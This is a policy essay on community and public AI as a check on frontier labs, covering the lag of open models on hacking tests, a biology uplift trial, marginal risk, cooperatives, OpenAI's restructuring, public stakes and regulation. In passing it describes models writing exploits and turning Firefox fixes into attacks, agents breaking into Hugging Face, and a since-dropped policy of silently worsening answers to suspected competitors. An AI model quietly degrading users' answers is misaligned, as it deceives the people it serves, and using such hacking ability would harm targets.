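AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because they come from fewer tests. They also don't show whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to plan a long job. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than its tests showed. Epoch AI used different tests, so its longer figure doesn't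 show that the gap has widened again.

The House committees say people can no longer assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind. Their evidence is an American frontier developer's report that GLM-5.3 could write complete exploits (working code that uses a flaw to break into a system) about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had come out five months earlier. A five-month lag on one skill is compatible with a lag of six or seven months on a broad index. The developer sells a closed product, so its claim calls for some caution.

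Other tests showed larger gaps. The UK and US governments' AI institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. CAISI, the US institute, had also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

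Lower prices also let attackers make more attempts. AISI paid about $85 for a long run of Claude Opus 4.5 on a simulated network, and estimates that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try about 71 times with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek got less far on average, so those attempts might all fail at the same step, but a criminal could use them on many poorly defended targets.

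### What the lag is worth to defenders

AISI sees the lag as preparation time. If defenders get a frontier model first, they can use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. A rough rule is

months exposed = months needed to repair − lag in months.

With a lag of six months, a browser maker that can find and fix a flaw in one month has five months to spare. A hospital that needs a year to replace the software on its scanners is exposed for six months. If the lag falls to four months, the hospital is exposed for eight.

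The rule assumes that defenders have the better model from the start. But a hospital outside Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, didn't get Mythos Preview and has to wait for its suppliers to act.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers. Firefox is open-source, so people can read a security fix in its code before Mozilla ships the update to users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The months of warning don't help much here, because the flaw becomes known only when somebody fixes it, so shipping the update faster would help more.

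Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and that Cisco has released open-weight models that look for flaws in code. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. He is probably right about hospitals, which are slow to install new software whichever side has the better model.

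### The laboratory trial

Hacking is the danger with the most evidence, but the most serious fear is that AI will help people make biological weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model could use public information to help someone spread an infectious disease. Amodei is worried about this risk, but he also has a commercial interest in the argument because his company sells closed models.

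*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) is the best test so far. In this randomised trial, held in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. They attempted tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who had AI.

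AI didn't help people complete the whole sequence, which 5.2% did with AI and 6.6% did without it, or four or five people in each group. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

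The trial's main limitation is that range, which runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. When so few people finish in either group, even a large effect is hard to detect. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who could act on advice that a beginner would get wrong, and none about models released since. It mainly shows that high scores on biology tests don't translate directly into skill at the bench.

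The age of the trial's models matters less when judging community AI. The models were about a year and a half old by December 2026, and fully open models may trail the frontier by about two years. If so, the trial's participants had better AI than a community-trained model would give them today, and it helped them modestly at most. The trial is much weaker evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How much does one more model add?

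Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that anyone who calls an open model dangerous should compare it with existing tools, such as search engines and closed models, and with existing defences. They found that most research on misuse hadn't done this, and that there was too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

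An attacker will generally use the best model available. Suppose an amateur could break into 8 of a town's 1,000 small businesses on his own, 10 with a community's model, and 30 with the best published model. Publishing the community's model would add 2 break-ins if it were the only model, but none if the better one were already online. A community model far behind the best open-weight models therefore adds almost no general hacking risk, and it hardly affects prices for the same reason.

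Community models behind the frontier can still spread dangerous capabilities in some cases. A small model trained on specialised data could be better than any general model at one dangerous task, so a laboratory consortium that pooled pathogen data would need to be careful even if its model were poor at everything else. A model for a neglected language could help scammers write convincing letters to its speakers. Fully open projects also publish their methods, which others can use with more compute, although the largest developers probably have better methods already.

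Marginal risk can mislead when people judge one release at a time. Suppose five companies publish models in turn, and each model lets the amateur break into 10% more businesses than the one before. No single release adds more than five break-ins, but the total rises from 30 to 48. A regulator should therefore also compare each new model with one from a few years earlier and check whether defences have kept up.

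### A tempting dilemma

Critics can argue that a community model strong enough to check the leading companies would also be strong enough to be dangerous, so a model too weak to be dangerous could not check anyone. Parth Asawa and Joseph Gonzalez come close to this conclusion in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), where they write that weaker open models would avoid the safety problem but leave power as consolidated as before.

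Community AI can reduce concentration without spreading dangerous capabilities. The danger of a model depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have, while its ability to check companies' power over access depends on who controls it. Apertus adds almost nothing for a hacker who can download GLM-5.3 for free, but the migration office in Ticino can still use it to translate papers if every American supplier cuts the office off. A hospital that can fall back on a public model is also better able to refuse a company's demands, even if the model can't find software flaws.

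The second half fails because a model can be strong at something harmless. Transkribus leads its market in reading old handwriting, which doesn't help anyone hack into a bank. Programming is a harder case, because finding flaws in your own software takes much the same skill as finding them in someone else's. A community that published a programming model good enough to replace Claude would probably also be publishing a good hacking tool. It could avoid this by keeping the weights on its own servers.

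The dilemma also leaves out what may be the worst case, a model that is dangerous but does not check anyone's power. Breaking into a business that runs old software takes a fixed level of capability, which trailing models eventually reach, while checking a government that has the best AI depends on how a model compares with that government's. A general-purpose model can therefore become good enough to break into a clinic's computers without ever becoming good enough to restrain a superpower. GLM-5.3 may already be such a model with respect to political power, though it does put pressure on prices.

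A community project two years behind the frontier on general tests would reach GLM-5.3's present level of hacking in about spring 2028, if it lags by the same amount on hacking, which nobody has measured. By then GLM-5.3 would have been available for more than a year, so the project would add very little. If companies stopped publishing weights, though, the community's model might overtake their best old model and become the strongest one anybody could download. It would start to limit prices at about the same time as it started to add danger. So for published general-purpose models, the dilemma has some truth in it only if companies stop publishing weights.

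### Owning a model without publishing it

A community can own a model without publishing it. A cooperative could train a model, or adapt a published one with its members' data, and keep the new weights on its own machines. Members would use the model through an account and vote on the rules. The table compares this with publishing the weights.

| | The cooperative publishes the weights | The cooperative keeps the weights |
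|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Anyone | Members and people they admit |
| Who can remove safeguards | Anyone | Its own staff, or a thief |
| What happens if the service closes | Copies keep running | Members lose the model |
| Who can inspect it | Anyone | People the cooperative invites |
| What happens to members' data | Rivals can profit from a model trained on it | Members can still bargain with it |

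Keeping the weights lets the cooperative ban a member who misuses the model, repair a weak safeguard, or withdraw the model. It also lets data coalitions contribute an archive without losing their bargaining power, as they would if they gave it to a fully open project. Te Hiku Media's licence for its Māori recordings takes a similar approach to data. However, no cooperative seems to have tried this with the weights of a powerful general-purpose model, so the case for it rests on reasoning rather than experience.

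Members give up a good deal in return. They depend on the cooperative much as customers depend on a company, except that they can vote. A member who is outvoted can leave but can't take a copy of the model. Outside researchers can't search the model for hidden flaws or loyalties without permission, and a court or a hostile government could shut down the whole service by seizing one set of servers. Keeping copies at ten member universities would reduce that danger but make theft more likely. If each site independently had a 1% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of a theft from at least one of the ten would be nearly 10%.

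The cooperative would also have to police its members, which conflicts with promises of privacy. Staff of the Inference Cooperative, for example, can't read messages in its encrypted enclaves, so they couldn't spot a member using its model to write malicious software. For now this hardly matters, because the member could download the same model and run it at home. It would matter a lot if the cooperative had a strong model that nobody else could get. Automatic screening inside the enclave might help, if members agreed to it.

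A cooperative could also keep a model for its members until a better one was freely available, and then publish it. Outsiders could then inspect and reuse the model, and attackers would gain almost nothing. Asawa and Gonzalez want institutions like this, between secrecy and unrestricted release, and compare them to patents, which give an inventor temporary protection in exchange for publishing the invention. They also want trusted researchers to have secure access to the internals of closed models, under rules that the labs don't control.

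They acknowledge that the frontier labs began with similar aims and changed when they needed large amounts of money. A cooperative that tried to build a powerful closed model would face the same temptation, and if it succeeded, it would itself hold concentrated power. They propose permanent funding from governments, industry and philanthropists as the remedy, but that would leave the cooperative dependent on those funders.

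### The case against holding back

Restricting open models has drawbacks too. Ben Brooks, in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people rely on digital services that they can't inspect, adapt or control. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other technology leaders argue that limits on open weights would concentrate power among a few closed providers and weaken cybersecurity (The Straits Times, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models*, 2026). Nvidia profits when more people run models, but that doesn't make the point about concentration wrong. If only four or five companies could lawfully offer strong models, each could cut off customers with less fear of losing them for good.

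Asawa and Gonzalez add that restrictions would keep knowledge inside the labs, so policymakers would have to rely on the labs' own advice to regulate them. They compare AI with nuclear weapons. The weapon designs were secret, but independent scientists understood the physics well enough to warn the public and challenge the government. Fewer and fewer people outside the companies understand frontier AI that well.

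The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* accepts concentration of power as necessary to control dangerous weapons. It predicts that advanced AI will make some very destructive weapons cheap to build and nearly impossible to defend against. It argues that keeping them from everyone else would require a monopoly, probably held by the US and Chinese governments. Ordinary people might still live well, it argues, because feeding and housing them would cost the rulers a tiny share of their wealth.

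A reply to the post rejects this, arguing that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and that the masses gained political rights when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. On this view, cheap weapons that favour the attacker would protect ordinary people from their rulers. The point about rulers is convincing, but the one about weapons is not. A peasant could aim a gun at one knight, while a plague would kill the neighbours of whoever released it, and the person most willing to release one is unlikely to be defending everybody's rights.

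Both writers are discussing AI far more capable than anything a cooperative could train now. Their disagreement matters for community AI mainly because of the rules governments might make for the most dangerous systems. A rule that covered every model would remove the protection against being cut off, even for models that don't pose the danger it is meant to prevent, such as a translation model.

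### Washington in late 2026

The Trump administration supports open weights. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the administration planned in August to exempt them from its voluntary review of advanced models. By mid-October it still hadn't published the framework, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The exemption is odd from a safety point of view because a company can correct a closed model after release, so testing before release matters more for an open one.

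Most of the political pressure targets Chinese models rather than openness. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In October, the government made public an order banning DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies' systems. The administration has also considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*), but it has not restricted them.

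On 20 November the House committees went further and urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want such models kept out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also proposed a national initiative for American open-weight models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the initiative would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. That access would amount to legal distillation, which the leading companies are trying to prevent.

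The two Republicans who chair those committees will lose their posts in January, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a Democratic agenda of investigations, incident reporting and possible audits of AI companies, and say its shape is still unclear. Lobbying has already begun. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

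Others want the leading labs to publish more, on conditions. Simon Hedlin argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, or it will leave the field to China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that labs seeking antitrust protection to cooperate on security should, in return, have to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. If the labs accepted, a cooperative would have a steadier supply of weights, though the companies would still choose what went into the models.

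The United States has limited power over models that foreign companies have already published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. China could also cut off community services' supply of models, since the House committees report that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced ones. The Inference Cooperative runs many Chinese models, so restrictions by either government could affect it.

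The effect of a future rule on these projects will depend heavily on which models it covers. If it applied to every open-weight model, Apertus and Olmo would have to pass the same tests as GLM-5.3 although they add much less danger, and a cooperative funded by monthly subscriptions couldn't pay for the testing. A rule limited to models above a measured level of hacking or biological skill would cover the strongest company releases and exempt most community projects.

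## Would other ways of checking the leading firms work better?

Some would work better against some kinds of power. Regulation can restrain political and military uses of AI that community projects hardly affect, and a public model at the frontier would limit prices more than a trailing one does. But a frontier project costs billions of dollars, governments that own shares in AI companies have a reason to protect them, and competition cases take years. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each approach checks each of the four kinds of power.

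| Approach | Restrains most | Restrains least | Main cost | Does it need community AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing community or public AI | Access | Politics and force | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | |
| Public project at the frontier | Prices and access | Force | Billions of dollars a year, and rising | No, but it would supply it |
| Public shares with votes | Direction | Access | Existing shareholders' money and control | No |
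| Rules on frontier training | Politics and force | Prices | Expert staff, and delays for companies | No, but a fallback makes rules easier to enforce |
| Competition law | Prices | Force | Years in court | Partly, since customers need somewhere to go |

### A public project at the frontier

The objection that trailing projects can't shape outcomes wouldn't apply to a commons that reached the frontier. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, asks governments to secure at least one "capstone model" that is permanently open, under democratic control, and at or near the frontier. Researchers and public bodies could then build smaller models from it. To make this possible, governments would give fully open projects computing time, fund good datasets and train more people to work on open models.

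The same white paper rates existing projects on a six-level scale of how public they are. Ai2's OLMo reaches only the fifth level because Ai2 trained it on Google's machines. Alia, a Spanish model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, reaches the sixth because the centre used its own supercomputer. Neither model is close to the frontier.

Sieker and colleagues also write that racing the commercial labs is neither realistic nor sustainable without far more public compute. This is hard to reconcile with the capstone model, because a project must keep up with the leaders' spending to stay near the frontier. They cite an estimate that the cost of frontier training runs grows 2.5 times a year. If a leading company spends $1 billion on this year's model and a public project matches it, then at that rate the company would spend $2.5 billion next year while the public project, on the same budget,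 would still spend $1 billion.

| Year | Leader's training run | Public project's run | Public project's spending as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| 2 | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | 40% |
| 3 | $6.3 billion | $1 billion | 16% |
| 4 | $15.6 billion | $1 billion | 6% |

Matching all four runs would cost about $25 billion, not including failed experiments or the cost of serving users. Current AI, probably the best-funded public effort, hopes to raise a tenth of that over five years. Distillation could make following the leading companies much cheaper, but they are trying to prevent it.

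Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects costs to grow well beyond this. He writes that by 2030 a frontier run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. He concludes that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the money. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies, which he thinks would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or one state. The partnership would do little for an institution that fears the US government, since the United States would lead it. Belfield also assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. If it stops doing so, small projects would have a better chance of catching up, and there would be less need for his partnership.

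In July 2026, Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, proposed a less expensive option. He wants a research commons with frontier-scale compute, top researchers, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies, so that scientists can work at the frontier without joining a private lab. He worries about a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do which research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the answers given to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism.

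Konwinski compares his commons to the internet, which stayed open because people like Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that nobody needed permission to build on it. But a protocol costs almost nothing to copy and gets more useful as more people adopt it, while frontier models go out of date and somebody has to pay to replace them. His commons would also need access to the leading companies' models, which those companies could withdraw. He lists what the commons needs but not who would vote on its decisions, so it might be open without being community-owned.

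If either project succeeded, it would supply strong weights that didn't depend on a company's strategy. That would limit prices and protect access far better than today's public models do. It would also raise the safety problem that most community projects avoid.

### What happened to OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit counterweight to Google. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and several researchers founded OpenAI, and their announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny part of it in the first few years.

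OpenAI later said that actual donations came to less than $140 million. In a 2024 post about its dispute with Musk, it said its leaders had realised by 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to need substantial resources and to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns.

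In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment and give staff a share of the profits, with the nonprofit in control. First-round investors could get back at most a hundred times their stake, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff or Microsoft's money and computers.

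In its December 2024 post *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission*, OpenAI said it again needed more capital than it had expected, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The recapitalisation that October removed the caps on profit and left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation still appoints the company's directors.

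OpenAI's need for capital drove its changes of 2019 and 2025, and each gave investors more. That is a serious warning for any commons that plans to reach the frontier with private money, but much weaker evidence about community ownership, which OpenAI never had. Its directors chose their own successors, and neither users nor the public had a vote. The case doesn't show what would happen to a tax-funded project either. CERN, the European physics laboratory, has belonged to its member states since 1954, and they fund it according to their national income. But CERN hasn't had to compete with companies offering its physicists fortunes to build a rival collider.

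OpenAI also did some of what its founders intended. ChatGPT forced Google to rush out competing products, and competition between the two has given customers better models for their money. OpenAI reached the frontier and became a check on Google, but it is now one of the companies people want to check.

### A share in the leading companies

Governments could also acquire part of the companies already at the frontier. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public half of the largest AI companies. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. They would pay a one-time tax in new shares, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. The fund would receive half of every class of share, including those with extra votes, so a founder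 with 60% of the votes would keep 30%. Companies that also do other business would have to split off their AI business, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office.

A commission of seven would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. Those directors could put workers' welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. With half of the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needs a majority, but it would need another shareholder's support to pass one. Of all the proposals here, this one would give the public the most direct influence over what the leading companies build.

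The bill would also create a concentration of power. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect, but the US Supreme Court has been weakening such limits on removal since 2020. A president who gained control of the commission would have half the votes in every large American AI company. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors, but that ban would do little if the same president controlled the officials who enforce it.

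The fund's payments are less certain than its control. According to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders values the fund at nearly $7 trillion and expects it to pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But the fund can't sell shares to make these payments, so the cash would have to come mostly from company dividends. OpenAI and Anthropic were still making losses, and large technology companies usually pay out well under 5% of their value.

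Altman's version is far smaller. According to *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026), a Financial Times report, he suggested that each leading American developer give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend. Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake* describes his model as a cross between the Alaska fund and Trump Accounts, savings accounts for children. If the companies in Sanders's bill are worth $14 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would come to about $100 a person.

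A 5% holding would give its owner little say over what a company does. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI hoped the offer would clear political obstacles, after US scrutiny had held up releases by both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had already raised the idea of a public fund and, as The Decoder notes, admitted that AI's gains might end up with a few firms "like OpenAI". A dividend would spread some of those gains, but it wouldn't stop the company from raising prices, cutting off a customer or selling its best model to an army.

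Shareholding can even weaken other checks. The US government already has stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute analysis reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's Tad DeHaven objects that the government now has a financial interest in some of the companies it regulates. Voters would have a similar interest if they received the payment Sanders describes. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%, that payment would fall by about $100 a person, and the companies would surely point this out.

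B Cavello, who directs work on emerging technologies at the Aspen Institute, told Mother Jones that relying on ownership stakes is "sort of accepting defeat on other forms of regulation". The public would have a stake in the companies but no control over them. This is a strong objection to Altman's plan but a weaker one to Sanders's, which would give the public votes and board seats. Cavello also doubts that Sanders's team wants stakes to be the only strategy. Cavello prefers public AI, which spreads the ability to build models instead of taking a share of the leading companies' revenue.

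Neither plan is close to becoming law. In June, *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, an AFP report on TAG24, gave the bill virtually no chance of passing and noted that Norway's fund, which Sanders admires, won't hold more than 10% of any listed company. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. The Democrats' win in the midterms improves the bill's prospects a little, but many Democrats would probably oppose it too.

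In October 2026 Canada's government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer well behind the leading firms. The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said the deal gives Canadians "a seat at the table", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won't be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*. The investment may protect Canada's access to AI by keeping a domestic supplier in business, but it gives Canada no vote at OpenAI or Google.

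### Regulation and competition law

A regulator can restrain an AI company without owning a model or part of the company. Belfield proposes that governments scrutinise any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. The company would have to report the run in advance and show that it was acceptably safe. It would also have to protect the weights from theft, let auditors check how its data centres were used, and submit the finished model to independent tests before release. A company that refused wouldn't be allowed enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

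He thinks this is feasible because frontier training is large, expensive and hard to hide. Regulators would have to watch only five to ten companies, and many steps in making the chips have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each of the goods controlled to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. These rules could check power that community projects can't, because a government can stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous system, regardless of who else has a weaker one.

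The compute threshold is a crude measure. When Belfield wrote, the usual figure was 10²⁶ operations, and by Epoch's estimates GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 would both have fallen below it. Belfield concedes that testing for dangerous abilities would be more direct, but a regulator often learns of such abilities only after training. A compute threshold does spare small projects such as INTELLECT-1, which used less than a thousandth of the limit.

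Chip controls could still hurt public projects. Belfield would let only countries with certified regulation import advanced chips, so the Apertus team's next supercomputer might depend on whether an international agency certified Swiss regulation. Governments could also use controls meant for reckless companies to block projects they dislike.

Competition law addresses the companies' hold on markets. In *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, Hanley and von Thun argue that the variety of AI products is largely an illusion, because a few giants control the cloud services, chips and data behind them. They say Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold two-thirds of the global cloud market. Authorities can block mergers, ban exclusive contracts and make a dominant company serve its rivals on fair terms.

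The difficulty with antitrust suits is that they are slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3. The judge ordered remedies in September 2025, a month after GPT-5 came out. He made Google share some search data and barred exclusive deals, including for its Gemini assistant, but didn't make it sell its Chrome browser. He wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, since Google now faced new rivals.

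A monopolist can therefore use the existence of alternatives in its defence. Microsoft tried this in its antitrust trial in the late 1990s by citing Linux as a competitor, but the judge didn't accept that Linux seriously threatened Windows on personal computers. A leading AI company could likewise point to Apertus or the Inference Cooperative, and a court would have to ask whether customers could switch to them in practice.

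### Do governments with their own models regulate better?

Advocates of public AI sometimes suggest that a state that builds models will understand AI companies better. In 1917 the US Navy set up its own aircraft factory in Philadelphia, partly to learn what planes cost to build before it negotiated with private manufacturers. A public AI team could similarly tell a regulator whether a company's claim about the cost of a safety test was plausible.

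There is little direct evidence that building a public model helps a government oversee AI companies, and the few cases don't fit that pattern. Switzerland has one of the best-known public models, but its government decided in February 2025 against a general AI law like the European Union's. Britain's AI Security Institute has become one of the leading testers of frontier models without training one. Its work suggests that regulators need expert staff and access to the companies' models more than a model of their own. Building one may still help to recruit those experts, who might not join an agency that only reviews other people's work.

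Combining development and regulation in one body also has a poor record. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics accused it of going easy on the industry. Congress split it up in 1974. A government that runs a national model could likewise be tempted to write rules that favor its own model. It is safer for public developers to lend staff and knowledge to a separate regulator.

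### Complements and opportunity costs

Tortorici and Scholz (2026), in *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, argue that cooperatives will stay marginal unless they work with unions, social movements and public institutions. Their best example of what a cooperative can add is a bill that the Drivers Cooperative in New York put forward on behalf of 80,000 drivers, to help them buy electric and wheelchair-accessible cars. An AI cooperative could likewise speak for its members when lawmakers write rules on data or on switching providers. The drivers' bill hadn't passed when Tortorici and Scholz wrote, so it doesn't show that a cooperative can win what it asks for.

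Law could also give community projects the computing capacity they lack. Cavello proposes reserving 20% of data centre capacity for public uses. A fifth of the $725 billion that the four largest spenders planned to invest in 2026 is $145 billion, about 950 times the award that Ai2 received. Spending isn't the same as capacity, and the companies would fight such a law, but even a much smaller share would be worth more than any grant a public project has won. Competition law matters to these projects too. If the Justice Department blocked Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, their main chip supplier wouldn't own the site where most of them publish.

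Community AI adds the most where the danger comes from the government itself. Tortorici and Scholz report that Microsoft blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court. Whatever happened, American regulation could hardly protect the court from an American order, and an American public fund's stake in Microsoft would not help either.

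The opposite view is that community AI diverts money and attention from measures that would work better. Even Tortorici and Scholz accept that unions and movements may reasonably see cooperatives as resource-intensive. It is fairer to compare funding for community AI with regulators' budgets than with the leading companies' spending, beside which it looks trivial. Current AI's commitments are about three times the £100 million that the British government used to launch the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

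The strength of the objection depends on who pays. A member who gives the Inference Cooperative $5 a month would probably have spent it on a ChatGPT subscription, and Schneider's evenings would not otherwise have gone to a lawsuit against Google. Public money and legislators' time are different. A ministry may have to choose between a national model and fifty more inspectors. Announcing a national model is also popular and offends no large company, so a government could use it to postpone a law that would offend one. Nobody has shown that this happens often. But if a government has to choose between a model and inspectors, and its main worry is the political or military use of frontier AI, the inspectors are probably the better use of the money.
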